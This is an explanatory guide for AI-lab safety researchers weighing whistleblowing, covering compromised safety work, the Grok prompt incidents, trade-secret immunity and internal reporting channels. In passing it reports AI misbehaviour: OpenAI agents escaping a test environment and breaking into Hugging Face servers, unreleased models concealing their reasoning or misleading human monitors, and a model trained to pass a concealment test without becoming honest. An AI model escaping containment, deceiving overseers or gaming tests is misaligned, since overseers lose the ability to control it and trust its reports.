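# Whistleblowing and forced resignation in AI labs: what a researcher can do when safety work has been compromised

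## What it means for safety work to be compromised

Companies that build the most capable AI systems employ safety researchers to find out how those systems could do harm and to prevent it. A researcher may test whether a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, write the filters that block such help, or look for signs that the model hides its reasoning from the people running it. Managers, customers and governments rely on the results, and hardly any of them can repeat the work. Sometimes a researcher discovers that the work no longer does what these people think it does, because someone has loosened a filter, withheld a finding, or described a test to a regulator more favorably than the results justified. The researcher then has to decide whether to tell anyone, and could lose their job over that decision.

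Safety work is compromised when someone alters, suppresses, misreports or repurposes safety research, a test or a safeguard, so that it no longer does or shows what the company tells others. Whistleblowing is when a current or former insider discloses wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone who may be able to act on it. This includes sending a memo to a board committee as well as talking to a journalist.

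A protected disclosure is a report for which the law shields the reporter from punishment, depending on who made it, what it said and who received it. The same facts may be protected in a letter to a regulator but not in a social media post. The law usually requires the reporter to have a reasonable belief, meaning one that a person with the same knowledge could reasonably hold, even if it proves wrong. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm by an employer because of the report. Most of the difficulty is in showing that the report was the reason, since few employers say so. Employers in the United States seldom need a reason, because most employees work at will, meaning either side may end the job at any time for any reason the law does not forbid.

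### Five kinds of compromise

Safety work can be compromised after the researcher has finished it. Suppose a researcher sets a filter to block detailed questions about growing dangerous pathogens, and a product team later relaxes it because it keeps refusing biology students. The product team may well be right to relax it, but the change compromises the work if the company keeps describing the stricter filter to people who depend on it.

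Suppression keeps research from readers without changing the research itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work). He also alleged that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. He described a general climate, which is weaker evidence than a specific paper that a named manager blocked. Companies also leave many results unpublished for ordinary reasons. Withholding a finding matters most when someone needed it to make a decision, such as whether to release a model, and never saw it.

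Misreporting means giving the public, investors or a regulator a false account of safety work. A company might announce that a model passed its safety tests when the tests were run on an earlier version, which was then trained further before release. Every number in the announcement could still be accurate. Misreporting is most relevant to a company's safety framework, because outsiders mostly rely on the company to tell them whether it follows the framework. A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models and deciding when they are too dangerous to train or release.

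Safety work can also fail when a team doesn't get the resources it was promised. A team that expected enough computing power for fifty tests but received enough for five will produce a report that is accurate but thin. If the report says "We found no evidence of deception", that will be true partly because the team ran so few tests. Complaints about resources tend to merge into broader ones about priorities. Fortune (2024) reported that when Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". Leike had co-led its team on controlling future, more powerful systems.

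The last kind of compromise is the use of safety work for a purpose its author did not accept. Suppose a researcher builds a test that detects when a model conceals its reasoning, and another team trains the model to score well on it. The model may learn to pass without becoming more honest, and the test is then no longer much use. Or suppose a researcher trains a classifier to flag incitement to violence, and the company retrains it to flag criticism of its owner. The classifier may work perfectly and the company may have deceived nobody, so the objection is a moral one to what the classifier is used for.

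### The changes to Grok's system prompt

The best-documented alterations are to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. It is only partly a safety measure, but editing one line can change the chatbot's behaviour for every user at once.

In February 2025 users noticed a line instructing Grok to ignore sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and said an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee, whom he did not name, had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed" xAI's culture. He added that Musk had no part in the change and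 that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out.

The next episode began at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok started inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and streaming services. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got similar claims in reply. She told reporters that the answers were too alike to be chance, so somebody must have hard-coded them (Newsday, 2025). xAI's explanation, nearly two days after the change, supported her. The company said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The employee had bypassed code review and violated xAI's internal policies and "core values". xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that no employee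 could edit them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It did not say what happened to the employee, as Engadget noted in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

In July the output was worse, and xAI blamed outdated code rather than a rogue employee. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced a run of antisemitic and pro-Nazi replies to a software update of 7 July that had brought back old instructions, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The update ran for 16 hours, and xAI apologised for the replies.

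This account is xAI's own, and there are reasons to think it is incomplete. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the line xAI blamed in July was missing from the history of its published prompts. He attributed this to a manual publishing process and did not allege deceit, but anyone relying on the published prompts would have had the wrong text. The prompt is also not the only control over Grok's answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspected further training or some other hidden adjustment. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for openness about such controls.

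xAI's accounts of the February and May incidents emphasize that the changes to Grok were unauthorized. In February, the offence xAI described was that an employee had added a line to Grok's prompt without asking anyone. If a manager had approved the same line, there would have been no such offence, but Grok would have given users the same answers. In July, Grok praised Hitler even though xAI reported no breach of permission.

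### Ownership and consent

A company usually doesn't need a researcher's permission to change their filter or paper. American copyright law treats the employer as the author of what employees write as part of their jobs ("work made for hire"), and employment contracts commonly assign inventions to the company as well. British law likewise gives the employer first ownership of copyright in employees' work unless the two sides agree otherwise. The owner may edit, shelve or repurpose the work. Some legal systems let authors object to the distortion of their creations, but the American right covers only certain works of visual art and excludes work made for hire. A researcher's lack of consent is therefore rarely a legal claim on its own. It may become one if the company promised something specific in a contract, such as a right to publish, or if the author is a university partner who kept some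 rights. Scientific custom gives researchers a little more control, since journals generally expect every listed author to approve a paper, and a researcher can ask to have their name taken off one.

There is a decent argument for letting staff change a safeguard without approval from whoever wrote the original instructions. Although this lets a manager weaken a safeguard, it also lets an engineer repair one overnight, as xAI's engineers had to do in July.

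Compromised safety work can matter in law when it involves a false statement, a breach of a binding duty or a serious danger. In the earlier example, relaxing the pathogen filter is by itself a business decision. If the company then assures a regulator or its investors that the strict filter is still running, it has made a false statement, and laws on fraud and consumer deception may apply. If a statute, a contract or an official order required the strict filter, relaxing it breaches a duty. Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, has given some of them legal force. If the researcher's tests show that the relaxed filter lets through instructions that could kill people, there is a serious danger to report even if the company made no false statement and breached no duty.

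In the United States, a danger that breaks no law is the weakest of these grounds. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) observes that many of the gravest risks from advanced AI are not yet illegal, while most state statutes protect only reports of legal violations. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch are arguing for a new federal statute, so they have a reason to stress this gap. Still, it is more useful for a researcher to ask who now believes something false, which rule applied and who could get hurt than to ask whether anyone had permission to change the work.

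### Why insiders matter, and why companies restrict them

Users caught the February change to Grok because they could read the prompt. In most of the industry, they could not have. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded no transparency about the system prompts of frontier systems at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic published prompts for its Claude models, but not for the service other firms use to build on them. When a company keeps its prompt secret, only its employees could notice a bad edit. Training data, failed tests and records of who overruled whom are much harder to see from outside than a prompt, which is about a page of plain English.

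*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended whistleblower protection and third-party testing. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Katyal (2019) argues that companies treat their algorithms as property and so resist scrutiny, even where people's rights are at stake. One of her examples from the 2010s is Christopher Wylie, who risked liability under his non-disclosure agreements to describe how Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. A series of federal inquiries followed.

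Outside testers could do much of this work, but so far companies have let them see little. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards let staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, work in its offices for six days, and METR reported on what it had been given access to, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. That access was unusually generous for the industry. Outsiders see even less of the models that a company uses only internally. The research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that companies have often not put safeguards on these models.

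Insiders can fill some of this gap, though what they disclose is often hard to check. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays a report by the news site Axios, which cited more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models had concealed how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". If the staff are right, few others could have raised the alarm. But the article does not name them, so readers can't tell whether a source tested the models carefully or is repeating what another team said.

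Some of the reasons companies restrict what employees disclose are good. A training method may be very valuable to a competitor. A description of a flaw in a safeguard also shows people how to get around it until the flaw is fixed. Early results are often wrong. A scoring mistake can make a harmless model look dangerous, or the reverse, and people will keep repeating a leaked number after it has been corrected. Colleagues may also stop writing down their doubts if they expect them to be leaked to the press.

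These reasons support limits on what an employee reveals and to whom, but not silence towards everyone, since a regulator can receive technical details without publishing them. A company can also invoke confidentiality to hide an embarrassment, and outsiders cannot easily tell when it does. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". OpenAI responded, in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), that rigorous debate is crucial and that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee.

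A dispute in October 2026 shows how little an outsider can settle, since both sides' accounts could be partly true. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three also maintain that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach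 of trust’*, it refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published, but does not describe that breach.

### The options in order

A researcher who suspects that safety work has been compromised normally starts by establishing what happened and keeping a record without breaking the law or the employment contract. The researcher then raises the matter inside the company, with a manager, through a hotline or before a committee of the board. If that fails or looks unsafe, the researcher can report to an authority with the power to investigate, and after that can speak to the press or the public. This order is the default because each step up to publication usually puts the information before more people and is harder to take back. The law doesn't always require it, and an urgent danger, or a manager who is part of the problem, can justify going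 straight to an authority. At any point the company may dismiss the researcher or make staying intolerable, and the researcher may resign, with or without a public explanation. A researcher who leaves then looks for other work, sometimes while pursuing a lawsuit.

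## Establishing what happened and keeping a lawful record

A researcher who notices that a published result differs from their own usually knows less than they think. They don't yet know which model the published result describes, who produced it, or whether anyone meant to mislead. Finding out is mostly ordinary work, and much of the legal danger at this stage comes from doing it carelessly, especially by copying files.

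### What to write down

The researcher should write a note on the day of the discovery, recording what they expected and why, what they found instead, the dates of both, and who else saw it. "I expected the release report to contain my result of 3 March, because my manager told me on 5 March that it would" will still be useful in a year, but "They buried my result" will not, because it mixes an observation (the result is missing) with a guess (someone removed it on purpose). The note should keep the two separate, because people may doubt the observation if the guess turns out to be wrong.

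The researcher can then check for innocent explanations, of which there are usually several. The team may have tested a later checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), and two checkpoints a week apart can behave quite differently. The team may also have moved to a new version of the test, or tested the model with its filters switched on. A reviewer may have decided that the automatic scorer was too strict. Most of these changes would leave a trace that the researcher can look for. For example, the settings of a test run should identify the checkpoint used.

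The researcher also needs to know who had authority to make the change and whether that person approved it, because whoever approved it should be able to explain it. Often the quickest way to check is to ask a colleague a routine question, such as "Which checkpoint is the safety table based on?" Asking is part of the job, and the answer may resolve the concern.

### An invented example: 12 harmful answers in 200

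In a hypothetical case, a researcher puts 200 dangerous requests to a model and gets 12 harmful answers, a rate of 6%. Two weeks later the company publishes a safety report saying that the model gave 4 harmful answers in 200, or 2%.

She should first find out whether the published figure is supposed to be her result. If it is, somebody reclassified eight answers, and she needs to know who and on what grounds. Chance could explain the difference only if the team ran the test a second time.

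Suppose it did. The usual quick check divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, which measures how much that difference would typically vary from one pair of runs to the next if the true rates were equal. Across both runs, 16 answers in 400 were harmful, or 4%, so:

z = (0.06 − 0.02) / √(0.04 × 0.96 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.04 / 0.0196 ≈ 2.0

Researchers conventionally treat a z above 1.96 as unlikely to be chance, and this result is only just above that. But the formula is an approximation that slightly overstates the evidence against chance when harmful answers are so few. Fisher's exact test avoids this by taking the 16 harmful answers as given and calculating how often a random division of the 400 answers into two equal runs would split those 16 by 12 to 4 or more unevenly, in either direction. That happens about 7% of the time (p ≈ 0.07), so chance could plausibly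 explain the difference. It is an even more plausible explanation if she compared thirty figures in the report with her own before finding this one, since about two in thirty would differ this much by chance.

The same rates would be much stronger evidence with 2,000 prompts per run. There would be 120 harmful answers against 40, z would be about 6.5, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a billion tries. She may not need 2,000 prompts if both runs used the same 200, because she can then compare the runs one prompt at a time. If all four harmful answers in the second run came from prompts that had also produced harmful answers in hers, then the results changed on eight prompts, all in the company's favour. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all eight would go the same way less than 1% of the time.

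Even a z of 6.5 shows only that the two runs had different underlying rates, not that anyone meant to mislead. Perhaps engineers trained the model further to refuse such requests, and the published 2% correctly describes the model that customers use. Or perhaps the team ran the test six times on the same model and published the lowest figure, which would make the report misleading even though the number is accurate. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) lists selective reporting of results and tests designed in a way that predictably understates what a model can do among the violations that outside evaluators are well placed to see. No statistical test on two numbers can tell these cases apart, so the researcher needs to know how many runs there were and who chose among them.

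She doesn't have to prove any of this before she reports it. The usual legal standard is a reasonable belief, and she is in a much better position to meet it if she has checked the checkpoint and asked about the scoring without getting an answer than if she has only compared two percentages.

### Notes, files and devices

Personal notes are the safest record to keep, though they carry some risk. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, in *Maintaining Confidentiality*, tells congressional offices to encourage whistleblowers to act on their own time, with their own resources and over secure channels. For a researcher, this means keeping notes in a paper notebook or on a personal device, outside working hours. A non-disclosure agreement generally covers information as well as documents, so a private notebook full of prompts and training details could breach it. A note such as "The table published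 on 20 March does not match my run of 3 March" contains no technical detail but is enough to find both records later. The other side may also obtain the notes in a lawsuit, so insults and speculation about motives are best left out.

Copying company files is risky. A researcher can usually keep their own contract, pay and equity records, and anything the company has published. Test results, internal messages, code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) normally belong to the company, and permission to read them at work doesn't include permission to take them home. Even sharing that seems harmless can get a researcher fired. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over a document he had shared with outsiders.

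A researcher can leave the files where they are and make a list of them. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, advises whistleblowers to gather what evidence they "legally and responsibly can" and to list documents that Congress can request. A regulator or a court can also use a list of titles, dates and locations. The company may delete the files first, but a lawyer can reduce that risk by formally demanding that the company preserve them, since deleting evidence after such a demand is dangerous for the company. The researcher can also send a manager a factual work email describing the discrepancy, which leaves a dated record in the company's systems.

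Work devices and accounts deserve particular caution because the company owns them and can probably see which files an employee opens, prints or forwards. The former Uber executive Mark MacGann, who disclosed more than 100,000 records, told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that carrying out suitcases of hard drives is "just not going to happen anymore" because of employee surveillance. Searching folders unrelated to one's own work, or deleting anything, will look bad in an access log even if the motive was good.

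Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at the bank BofI, made several of these mistakes. He gave documents to a federal banking regulator. According to Orrick's *Whistleblower’s Ability to Breach Confidentiality Agreement* (2017), he also copied bank files to a personal USB drive, opened some on his girlfriend's computer, and emailed his mother a spreadsheet that contained customers' social security numbers. In a sworn statement that the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California quoted in its *Erhart Order* (2016), he admitted deleting emails and documents from his work laptop to make it harder for the bank to follow "our audit trail".

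BofI sued him. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, the court ruled in 2017 that the public interest in protecting whistleblowers clearly outweighed the confidentiality agreement for his disclosures to federal regulators. A jury would have to decide whether taking the documents was justified as "reasonably necessary" to support his allegations. The bank had not shown a "wholesale stripping" of its files. Littler's *Trade Secrets and Whistleblower Disclosures* adds that he had sent files to his mother for safekeeping, and that the court did not rule out his whistleblower defences for this either.

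Relying on that result would be unwise. Another JD Supra article describes two decisions with the opposite result. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a federal court applying California law held that a whistleblower may not "pilfer" an employer's documents merely because they might help expose wrongdoing. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), a federal appeals court declined to adopt a whistleblower exception to confidentiality agreements and upheld judgment against the employee. A researcher can't know which approach a judge will take, but taking three relevant pages is easier to defend than taking a whole drive.

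### The trade-secret immunity

Test methods and unpublished results can be trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that the owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An employer can sue over the disclosure of a trade secret. Stealing one is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. To convict, a prosecutor must show that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner.

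Congress added an exception for whistleblowers, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Its wording tightly limits what a researcher can safely do.

The immunity protects an "individual" from criminal and civil liability "under any Federal or State trade secret law", so a company may still try to sue for breach of contract or for taking its property. It covers "disclosure" of a secret, but the section expressly preserves liability for acts that are otherwise illegal, such as accessing material by unauthorised means, so it does not protect a researcher who uses a colleague's password to get the material.

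The disclosure must be made "in confidence" to a federal, state or local official, "either directly or indirectly", or to an attorney. The immunity therefore covers sending documents to a lawyer who passes them to a regulator, but not sending them to a journalist, a member of the public or an outside safety group. METR, the evaluator that Tomek Korbak says it was his job to talk to, is neither an official nor a lawyer. On its plain wording, the immunity also excludes disclosures to foreign regulators.

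The purpose must be "solely" to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law". Suspicion is enough, so the researcher can be wrong, but there must be a law that someone may have broken. This leaves a serious gap for AI safety. If a company lawfully releases a model that its own tests show to be dangerous, and misleads nobody about it, a researcher who sends the test results to a federal agency may have no immunity at all. Gitau and colleagues support a federal bill that would protect AI workers from retaliation for reporting a "substantial and specific danger", but it had not become law as of July 2026. Before disclosing anything secret, the researcher should try to identify a law that may have been broken, with a lawyer's help. The suspected violation might be a false statement to investors or a breach of SB 53.

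The section also lets a researcher put trade secrets in a sealed court filing, including in a retaliation lawsuit. It requires employers to mention the immunity, or refer to a policy on reporting, in confidentiality agreements made or updated since May 2016. An employer that doesn't can still sue, but it can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee under the Act.

### How courts have applied it

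So far, the immunity has mostly not stopped companies from taking whistleblowers to court. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, a director at the company, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts. Security cameras had recorded him leaving the office with boxes and a shopping bag of documents a few days after company lawyers interviewed him in an internal investigation. He gave documents to his lawyer and invoked the immunity.

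The judge treated it as an affirmative defence, which the employee has to prove, and refused to dismiss the case. Nobody had yet established which documents Loftus took, whether his lawyer had all of them, or whether he planned to use them for anything else. The judge also noted that it was unclear what violation of law Loftus was reporting. He ordered Loftus and his lawyer to hand the documents to the court by the next day, destroy all copies, and state under oath whether anyone else had received them.

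The legal scholar Peter Menell argues in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that the judge got this wrong. He points out that Congress wrote "immunity" to spare whistleblowers the cost of defending a lawsuit. Once an employee swears that he gave the documents only to a lawyer or an official for a permitted purpose, Menell would require the employer to produce concrete evidence to the contrary. He also objects that the order gave Unum an early look at what a government investigation might contain.

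Menell's reading fits the purpose of the law better, but it might not have protected Loftus from the order. The judge based the order on a separate claim of conversion (wrongfully keeping someone else's property), which the immunity does not mention. Menell answers that the federal court would have had no basis to hear that claim once the trade-secret claims were gone. The judge thought he could still have heard it, and Unum could have tried bringing it in state court anyway.

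Employees have done better when the facts were clear from the start. Michael Pircio worked for a consulting firm that served the energy company FirstEnergy. After a bribery scandal involving a former FirstEnergy subsidiary broke in 2020, he downloaded 57 files and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Both companies sued him. In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio agreed that the immunity is an affirmative defence. It still dismissed the trade-secret claims, because the companies had attached to their complaint a letter in which Pircio's lawyer confirmed that Pircio had shared the files only with him and, through him, with the government.

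The companies argued that Pircio had not acted "solely" to report a violation because he might have had other motives. The judge replied that impure motives did not matter when there was no sign he had shared the files more widely than the law allows. The judge also rejected an argument that the immunity covers disclosing files but not obtaining them, since a whistleblower could then be protected for disclosing a document but liable for having it.

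The immunity does not block computer-hacking claims, but the companies' claim failed because the judge held that the federal hacking statute did not cover an employee who misused access he already had. The Supreme Court read that statute in a similarly narrow way three months later, in *Van Buren v. United States*. The judge in Pircio's case still left the companies free to pursue their remaining claims, including part of the contract claim, in state court.

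The Ohio judge distinguished Pircio's case from two others in which employees had sent company files to their personal email accounts. The courts in those cases refused to end them early because they could not tell where the documents had gone or why. This is a good reason to give anything sensitive straight to a lawyer, if at all, and to have the lawyer record who received it. Who sues first can also matter. The law firm Seyfarth (2018) observes that because Unum sued first, its complaint set the facts the judge could consider, and Loftus had filed no case of his own to explain what he was investigating.

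Employers' lawyers know how to contest the immunity. IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* (2020) advises companies not to concede that it applies, since a whistleblower has to meet all of its requirements. The article also recommends seeking injunctions and court-ordered seizure of the material without advance notice to the employee. Even a whistleblower who wins such a case can spend a year fighting it. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, in *Congress Obligations When Working With Whistleblowers*, warns that even meritless lawsuits can badly disrupt a whistleblower's career and personal life.

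### When to see a lawyer

The best time to consult a lawyer is before copying a file, sending anything outside the company or signing a new agreement. A researcher doesn't need a lawyer just to ask which checkpoint a table describes, but probably needs one after being told to drop the question.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice from a lawyer. It normally covers a first consultation even if the researcher never hires the lawyer. The privilege doesn't make the underlying facts secret, and a company document doesn't become privileged because the researcher gives it to a lawyer. The researcher can lose the protection by forwarding the lawyer's advice to a friend or by writing to the lawyer from a work account. The company's lawyers are no substitute for the researcher's own, because they represent the company, which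 can decide to reveal what an employee told them. A chatbot is no substitute either, especially one made by the researcher's employer.

Cost puts many people off. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, puts legal fees in retaliation cases at commonly $20,000 to $200,000. It lists three organisations that offer free legal advice and grants, including for expenses a whistleblower has yet to incur. All three accept anonymous first consultations. The main differences are in what they pay for:

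| Organisation | What it funds | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| LASST, which runs a legal defence fund for AI safety whistleblowers | Outside lawyers and other costs of legal proceedings | US legal issues only; no living, security or mental health costs |
| Psst | Legal proceedings, living expenses, security, mental health support | Limited funding for outside lawyers |
| The Signals Network | Outside lawyers, living expenses, security, mental health support | No long-term living expenses |

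Psst also runs an encrypted "safe" that matches similar reports, so that several people can come forward together. It may suit a researcher whose concern is lawful but troubling, since AIWI describes it as experienced with such cases. The grants guide lists Psst's conversations as privileged, but AIWI's *Contact Hub*, as of July 2026, notes that Psst's privileged consultations are "barred in California". A researcher there should find out whether a conversation would be privileged before describing anything.

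Whistleblower Aid is a legal organisation that represents clients directly, and about half its cases involve technology companies. Its clients have included Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former security chief. Its only fee is a small share of any reward from the SEC. In Britain, the charity Protect advises on roughly 3,000 cases a year, but it is not a law firm.

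A researcher who isn't yet sure there is a problem may want a technical opinion before a legal one. AIWI runs a free service for this called *Third Opinion*. The researcher submits a question anonymously through a tool built on Tor, software that hides where a message comes from. AIWI and the researcher then choose independent experts, and AIWI passes questions and answers between the researcher and the experts. In the invented example, the researcher could ask how much a harmful-answer rate usually moves between checkpoints. She should change the numbers, because anyone who has read the published report would recognise "4 in 200".

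The service is not for confidential information. AIWI warns on its contact page that conversations about finding support are not privileged and could come out in later legal proceedings. If a researcher can't ask the question without revealing confidential details, it is better to start with a lawyer, who can often bring in a technical expert under privilege.

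## Raising the matter inside the company

A company's own staff can correct a misleading safety table faster than anyone outside. A colleague can restore a filter in an afternoon, while a regulator might need months to learn that the filter existed. Most whistleblowers raise the matter with their employer first. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page calling on AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites a 2021 SEC report that found three-quarters of the people the SEC rewarded had first tried to resolve the matter internally.

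Raising a concern internally also reveals it to people who control the researcher's job. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research by Kohn and others in which internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. If nearly everyone reports internally first, internal reporters will make up most of the cases even if going outside is just as risky, so the figure alone doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous. AIWI also relays the advice of the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers. That seems right for fraud ordered by leadership, but excessive for a dispute over scoring. AIWI suggests asking how likely senior management is to be unaware of the problem. The more likely this is, the more an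 internal report can achieve.

### From a colleague to the board

The person who made the change can usually explain it or undo it the same day. In the invented example, where the company published 4 harmful answers in 200 and the researcher had found 12, that person is whoever reclassified the eight answers or chose a different run. If she asks them, she loses any anonymity, and she warns them if they did falsify the result, so she should skip this step if she already has evidence of falsification. Otherwise, the most likely problem is that she gets only a partial explanation, such as "we cleaned up the scoring". She will get further by asking which eight answers changed and why.

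Her manager can order a new run, hold back a report or take the question to whoever decides on the release. The manager will know who raised the concern and will probably have to tell others to act on it. Delay is a particular danger, because a promise to look into the concern after the launch helps little if the table was meant to inform the launch decision. A manager who approved the change will also be judging their own decision.

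A concern about the work can also turn into a complaint about the person who raised it, such as that she is difficult to work with. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) prohibits retaliation but excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition. The exclusion is reasonable, since a report shouldn't make anyone immune from criticism, but a vindictive manager could use it to present retaliation as feedback. A dated written report helps because it shows whether the concern came before the criticism.

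Some companies have an officer responsible for the safety framework, who can decide whether a release complies with it. Anthropic calls this person the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer can protect a reporter's name better than a manager can, but may have approved the release in question. Anthropic addressed this conflict in its 2024 framework by promising a way to take reports about the officer's conduct to the board. Many companies document no such role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on whether their frameworks provide for a dedicated executive risk officer. The median score was 0%, and only Anthropic, at 75%, described a similar position in detail.

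Compliance staff can interview people and collect records across teams, which a researcher can't safely do alone. At OpenAI they also run the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline opened in April 2024. The company says it cannot see metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter. The content of a report may still identify them, for example if it describes a test that only one person ran.

How OpenAI classifies a report greatly affects how it handles it. It treats violations of law and intentional violations of its AI policies as misconduct. In those cases, an investigator gathers documents, interviews those involved and tries to determine whether someone broke a rule. An "AI Safety Concern" instead gets a review by compliance staff and subject experts, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. They look at whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They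 may conclude that this happened, but that would not make a wrong published table correct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as an example of a safety concern, so a researcher with evidence that someone broke the framework on purpose should call it suspected misconduct and explain why.

The board can overrule the chief executive, but it meets rarely and gets most of its information from managers. If an employee writes to the board, a director might forward the letter to the manager it criticises for comment, and might include the employee's name. At OpenAI, compliance staff may escalate a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI found nothing in the company's policy that lets employees go to the committee directly or appeal an outcome. An employee can still write to a director, but a lawyer should first check whether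 the law would protect the letter.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles technical dissent among its own staff more thoroughly. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes its procedure as a possible model for a government AI project. A panel of three reviews the dissent, ideally people with relevant expertise from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal, and can stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this a resolution mechanism because the agency must try to settle the disagreement, whereas a reporting mechanism only ensures that leaders hear about it. OpenAI's review of safety concerns is closer to a reporting mechanism. Even good procedures don't remove the fear of retaliation. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this fear has often deterred government employees from using dissent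 channels, and that retaliation has occasionally occurred.

### The channel that SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports (Labor Code section 1107.1, reproduced by FindLaw). A large frontier developer is a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The process is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may use it if they believe in good faith that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities present a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

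The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets a high bar for catastrophic risk. It defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

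The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. For anonymous reports, this requires a system that carries messages both ways. At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. A report that arrives just after one of these quarterly updates might not reach the board for almost three months, which is too long if the company plans to release the model next week.

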